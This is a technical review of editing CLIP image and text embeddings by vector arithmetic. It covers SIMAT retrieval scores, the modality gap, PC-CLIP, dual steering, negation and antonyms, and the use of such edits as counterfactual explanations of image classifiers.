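Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, built SIMAT, a test of editing image embeddings with text vectors. It has 5,989 cropped photographs, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a man sitting on a chair. Each of its 17,996 queries replaces one of the three, for instance "man" with "woman". The method adds the difference between the two word embeddings to the photograph's embedding and retrieves the closest other photograph. A separate image-text model, OSCAR, then classifies whether the target caption fits the retrieved photograph. Queries count only if OSCAR classified the original photograph as fitting its original caption but not the target caption, so retrieving a near-copy doesn't help.

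| Method, original CLIP | Score |
|---|---|
| Add the difference, $\lambda=1$ | 15.9% |
| Add the difference, $\lambda=3$ | 35.4% |
| Replace the photograph with its closest caption, then add the difference | 39.7% |
| Search with the target caption itself | 65.9% |

The last row shows a search with the right caption, which is the practical upper limit, and even that search often fails. With $\lambda=3$, the edit reaches just over half of that limit. Editing the closest caption does slightly better than editing the photograph, even though a caption that names only a subject, relation and object omits most of the scene.

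We would expect the improvement from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=3$ if text differences point only partly in the right direction. A longer step also moves the query further sideways, but this doesn't necessarily change the search results. If photographs hardly vary in some direction, moving the query that way changes all their scores by nearly the same amount and leaves their order intact.

Couairon and colleagues then trained a linear layer on top of each frozen encoder, using COCO and several fixed temperatures. The best score, 48.2%, came at a temperature of 0.1 with $\lambda=1$. They report an improvement of 33 percentage points over the original model at $\lambda=1$, but the improvement is about 13 points over the original model at its better $\lambda$. Ordinary retrieval on COCO worked best at a temperature of 0.01, so the best temperature for matching photographs with captions isn't the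 best for arithmetic.

The team also applied the same differences to captions instead of photographs. The fine-tuned CLIP text encoder led to the right caption for 82.4% of queries. FastText, which builds a sentence's vector from the vectors of its words, reached 94.4%, but its score on photographs was no better, at 47.5%. Arithmetic that works well on text can therefore fail on images.

In a common failure, the search found the right object but changed the relation. One query asked to replace "boat" with "bed", and the researchers suspect that the search prioritized keeping a dog that was also in the picture. SIMAT may miss other unwanted changes because the target caption covers only the subject, relation and object. A result with a different background or number of people can still count as a success.

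### Smaller gaps and better differences

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, used SIMAT to test whether reducing the gap improves arithmetic. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, with and without extra loss terms. One term moves matching pairs closer together, and the others spread the embeddings more evenly over the sphere. The gap measures below are for embeddings with 128 dimensions, and the SIMAT scores use $\lambda=1$:

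| Training loss | Distance between means | Images and texts separable | SIMAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 0.66 | 100% | 36.0 |
| With alignment, and spreading within each modality | 0.08 | 73% | 42.2 |
| Also with spreading across modalities | 0.14 | 83% | 42.5 |

Fahim and colleagues suggest that closing the gap could benefit arithmetic. But the edit subtracts one text embedding from another, so the distance between the means can't affect it directly. The new terms also changed how the embeddings vary within each modality, which seems a more likely cause of the improvement. Centering the first model's embeddings and repeating the test would help separate the two effects. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) also evaluates fine-tuned models on SIMAT and reports stable scores for its own training method.

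A more direct approach is to train on differences. In *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 captioned COCO images and had a language model use the captions to describe how the images in each pair differ. Filtering left about 560,000 descriptions. They then trained CLIP's text encoder so that each description's embedding matches the difference between the two image embeddings, and called the resulting model PC-CLIP.

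The models then received pairs of images and a statement about how the two images differ, such as which one shows the larger animal. On four datasets, the original CLIP was right for 51.7% to 54.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. PC-CLIP reached 58.5% to 67.6%. CLIP models fine-tuned on the same images without comparisons stayed below 56%, so PC-CLIP's gain came from the comparisons.

The gap may have contributed to CLIP's poor result. The score is $(x_1-x_2)\cdot t$, where $t$ is the embedding of the whole statement. The image mean cancels in the subtraction, but the text mean remains in $t$, so the score is biased toward whichever image lies closer to the text mean, regardless of the question. Centering the statement embeddings would remove this bias, but Sam and colleagues didn't test it.

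PC-CLIP learns to embed sentences that describe differences, but an edit subtracts one embedding from another. Sam and colleagues tested whether the two give similar vectors. For three easily confused pairs of classes in each of five datasets, they subtracted one class name's embedding from the other's and compared the result with the embedding of a sentence describing how the classes differ. The average cosines were between −0.19 and 0.08 for CLIP and between −0.07 and 0.27 for PC-CLIP. PC-CLIP's training improved the agreement on every dataset, but most pairs of vectors were still close to perpendicular.

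They also report distances for the reversed difference, as evidence that training didn't simply collapse the embeddings. Reversing a vector only flips the sign of its cosine, so these figures follow from the first set and add no evidence.

### Halfway between a cat and a dog

An edit can fail even when it doesn't cross the gap. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, started with the text embedding of "a photo of one cat" in the model MetaCLIP-2 and moved it in a straight line towards "dog". At each step they computed the model's probability for each photograph in a set. Partway along, the most probable photograph showed both a cat and a dog.

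A few invented cosines show how this happens. Halfway between the two texts, and ignoring the rescaling, a photograph's score is the average of its scores for "cat" and "dog":

| Photograph | "Cat" | "Dog" | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Cat and dog | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The photograph with both animals ranks below the cat photograph at the start and below the dog photograph at the end, but ranks first in the middle. A weak edit of a cat photograph can likewise return a picture with both animals, because such a picture still resembles the original. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines which animals the result contains.

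Park and colleagues propose an alternative called dual steering. It moves the text embedding so that the average of the candidate image embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities, moves in the chosen direction, rather than moving the text embedding itself in a straight line. They prove that this changes unrelated attributes as little as possible if a linear classifier measures the concept exactly. In their tests, dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated content better than straight steps did, though straight steps sometimes did well too, especially when the direction was the difference between two average embeddings.

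Dual steering needs a set of candidate images, so its path depends on which ones we choose. It also corrects the path but not what the direction means. If the direction separates cats from dogs but also indoor from outdoor scenes, the edit may change both the animal and the setting.

### Negation and opposites

If we subtract the text vector for "dog" from an image embedding to remove a dog, the result may not resemble the embedding of any photograph without one. "No dog" doesn't specify a picture the way "cat" does, because a beach without a dog could have a person there instead, or only sand. The subtraction also moves every image embedding by the same vector, including those of photographs that never had a dog.

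Adding a negated phrase doesn't solve this. In SpLiCE's measurements, a word and the same word preceded by "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, which puts them about 0.51 apart, roughly half the distance between two typical captions. Adding "not a dog" to an image embedding would therefore mostly add "dog". Subtracting "dog" from "not a dog" first leaves a short vector, and much of that vector may reflect the wording of negative sentences rather than the absence of a dog.

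Antonyms cause a related problem because their vectors don't point in opposite directions. After centering, pairs of antonyms had an average cosine of 0.14, not −1. If "young" and "old" are typical, subtracting "young" from a portrait slightly lowers its score for "old". Using the difference between the two words avoids this, but it only helps if that difference matches how faces change with age. Couairon and colleagues left such changes, including "young" to "old" and "dirty" to "clean", for future work.

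Word order adds to the difficulty. Sam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CLIP treats a sentence much like an unordered set of words. "Not red but blue" would then have nearly the same embedding as "not blue but red", although the two phrases describe opposite edits. This could also explain why CLIP's accuracy on comparisons is barely above chance. If "the first is larger than the second" and its reverse have the same embedding, the score can't show which picture has the larger animal.

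### A changed prediction as an explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a model to give another answer. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) presents CounTEX, a method that generates such explanations with text. CounTEX links a classifier's features to CLIP's embedding space, adds a weighted combination of text-based concept directions until the prediction changes, and reports the weights as the explanation. One explanation might be that the model would have answered "wolf" if there had been more snow and less grass.

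For a zero-shot classifier, a simple edit of this kind changes the answer by construction. The lead of class $B$ over class $A$ after the edit is

$$q\cdot(t_B-t_A)=x\cdot(t_B-t_A)+\lambda\,\|t_B-t_A\|^2.$$

The last term is positive for any two different texts. Suppose $A$ leads by 0.15 and the texts have the typical squared distance of 0.98. Then $\lambda=0.16$ puts $B$ ahead, whatever the photograph shows. The edit changes the score of every other class $C$ by $\lambda\,(t_B-t_A)\cdot t_C$, which is also the same for every photograph. These changes therefore measure how the text embeddings relate to one another, not how the image encoder would respond to a different picture.

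A classifier trained on images gives a less circular test, but it may respond to the sideways part of the step. Suppose its output rises by 2 for each unit in the intended direction and by 1 for each unit sideways. With a cosine of 0.3, a step of length 1 changes the output by

$$0.3\times2+0.95\times1=1.55.$$

More than 60% of this change comes from movement that a real change in the picture would not cause, so the explanation would overstate the importance of the named concept. If the sideways part had the opposite effect, the explanation could miss a very important concept.

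A large $\lambda$ makes this worse. For a photograph with caption $A$ and an unrelated caption $B$, CLIP's averages give these cosines after the edit:

| Strength | Cosine with the original photograph | Cosine with the image mean |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| $\lambda=3$ | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The last column assumes that the text difference is orthogonal to the image mean. At $\lambda=3$, the edited embedding is less similar to the original than two unrelated photographs are to each other on average (a cosine of 0.47). The effect should be smaller for single words, which usually lie closer together than captions do. Still, an edit strength that works well in a search may be unsuitable for a counterfactual, because a search always returns a real photograph, while in a counterfactual the classifier receives the edited vector itself.

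### Comparing edited embeddings with real images

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* tests whether edited embeddings look like real ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues used FashionIQ, in which each example has a source image, a target image and a caption describing the change. They added the caption's embedding to the source image's embedding. For comparison, they added only the part of the caption's embedding that their autoencoder represents with bimodal atoms, which are active for both images and texts.

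They then measured the distance from each edited embedding to its tenth-nearest target image, and did the same for the target images themselves. Using this distance alone, they tried to tell the two groups apart. An accuracy of 0.50 would mean that the edited embeddings are as close to real images as real images are to one another. Recall is the average of how often the target was among the first 10 and the first 50 results. Each cell gives the value for the whole caption and then for the bimodal part:

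| Model | Accuracy at telling edited from real | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.95 → 0.76 | 0.743 → 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 → 0.68 | 0.788 → 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 → 0.72 | 0.818 → 0.820 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 → 0.70 | 0.794 → 0.812 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 0.787 → 0.798 |

For CLIP's ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 0.97 to either 0.77 or 0.63 (the published tables differ), and recall rose from 0.681 to 0.683.

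The restriction made the edited embeddings much more realistic, but recall rose by at most 1.8 points. Queries that were almost perfectly distinguishable from real images could still retrieve the right ones. A good retrieval score, including on SIMAT, is therefore weak evidence that an edited embedding is realistic enough for a counterfactual.

The experiment adds a single caption instead of the difference between text vectors, so the ordinary query still contains the text mean. Removing the text-only atoms eliminates most of that mean. Centering the caption first might achieve much of the same improvement without an autoencoder, but Dhimoïla and colleagues didn't try it.

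Closeness to real images isn't enough either. The unedited source image passes this test perfectly, although nothing about it has changed. A fuller check of a counterfactual from $A$ to $B$ would have five steps:

1. Collect photographs with $A$, and two separate sets of similar photographs with $B$.
2. Edit the embeddings of the first group and rescale them to length 1.
3. Compare their distances to the first set of $B$ photographs with the distances from the second set to the first.
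4. Inspect the nearest real photographs to see whether they show $B$ and otherwise resemble the original.
5. Compare the average change in the classifier's output with the difference between its outputs for real photographs with $A$ and with $B$.

Repeating the last step with random vectors of the same length would show how much any large disturbance changes the output. If random vectors change the prediction as often as the text difference does, the change isn't evidence that the named concept matters.

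### Where to expect success and failure

Vector arithmetic is most likely to work when we replace one common, visible thing with another, use the difference between two similar phrases, and search among real photographs. The starting photograph then supplies the rest of the scene, and we can tune $\lambda$ on examples. Even then, the SIMAT results suggest that roughly half the edits will fail. Swapping the colours of two objects, removing objects and negating descriptions are much less likely to work.

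When an explanation needs the edited embedding itself, a direction learned from photographs is safer than one taken from text. The average difference $d_I$ between two groups of photographs follows the variation among images, provided the groups differ only in the concept of interest. Computing it requires labelled photographs, which using text was meant to avoid, but a few dozen pairs may be enough to check whether the text difference points the same way. If a concept has too few photographs for this check, a text-based edit can suggest a hypothesis about the classifier, which we would then need to test on real or edited pictures.
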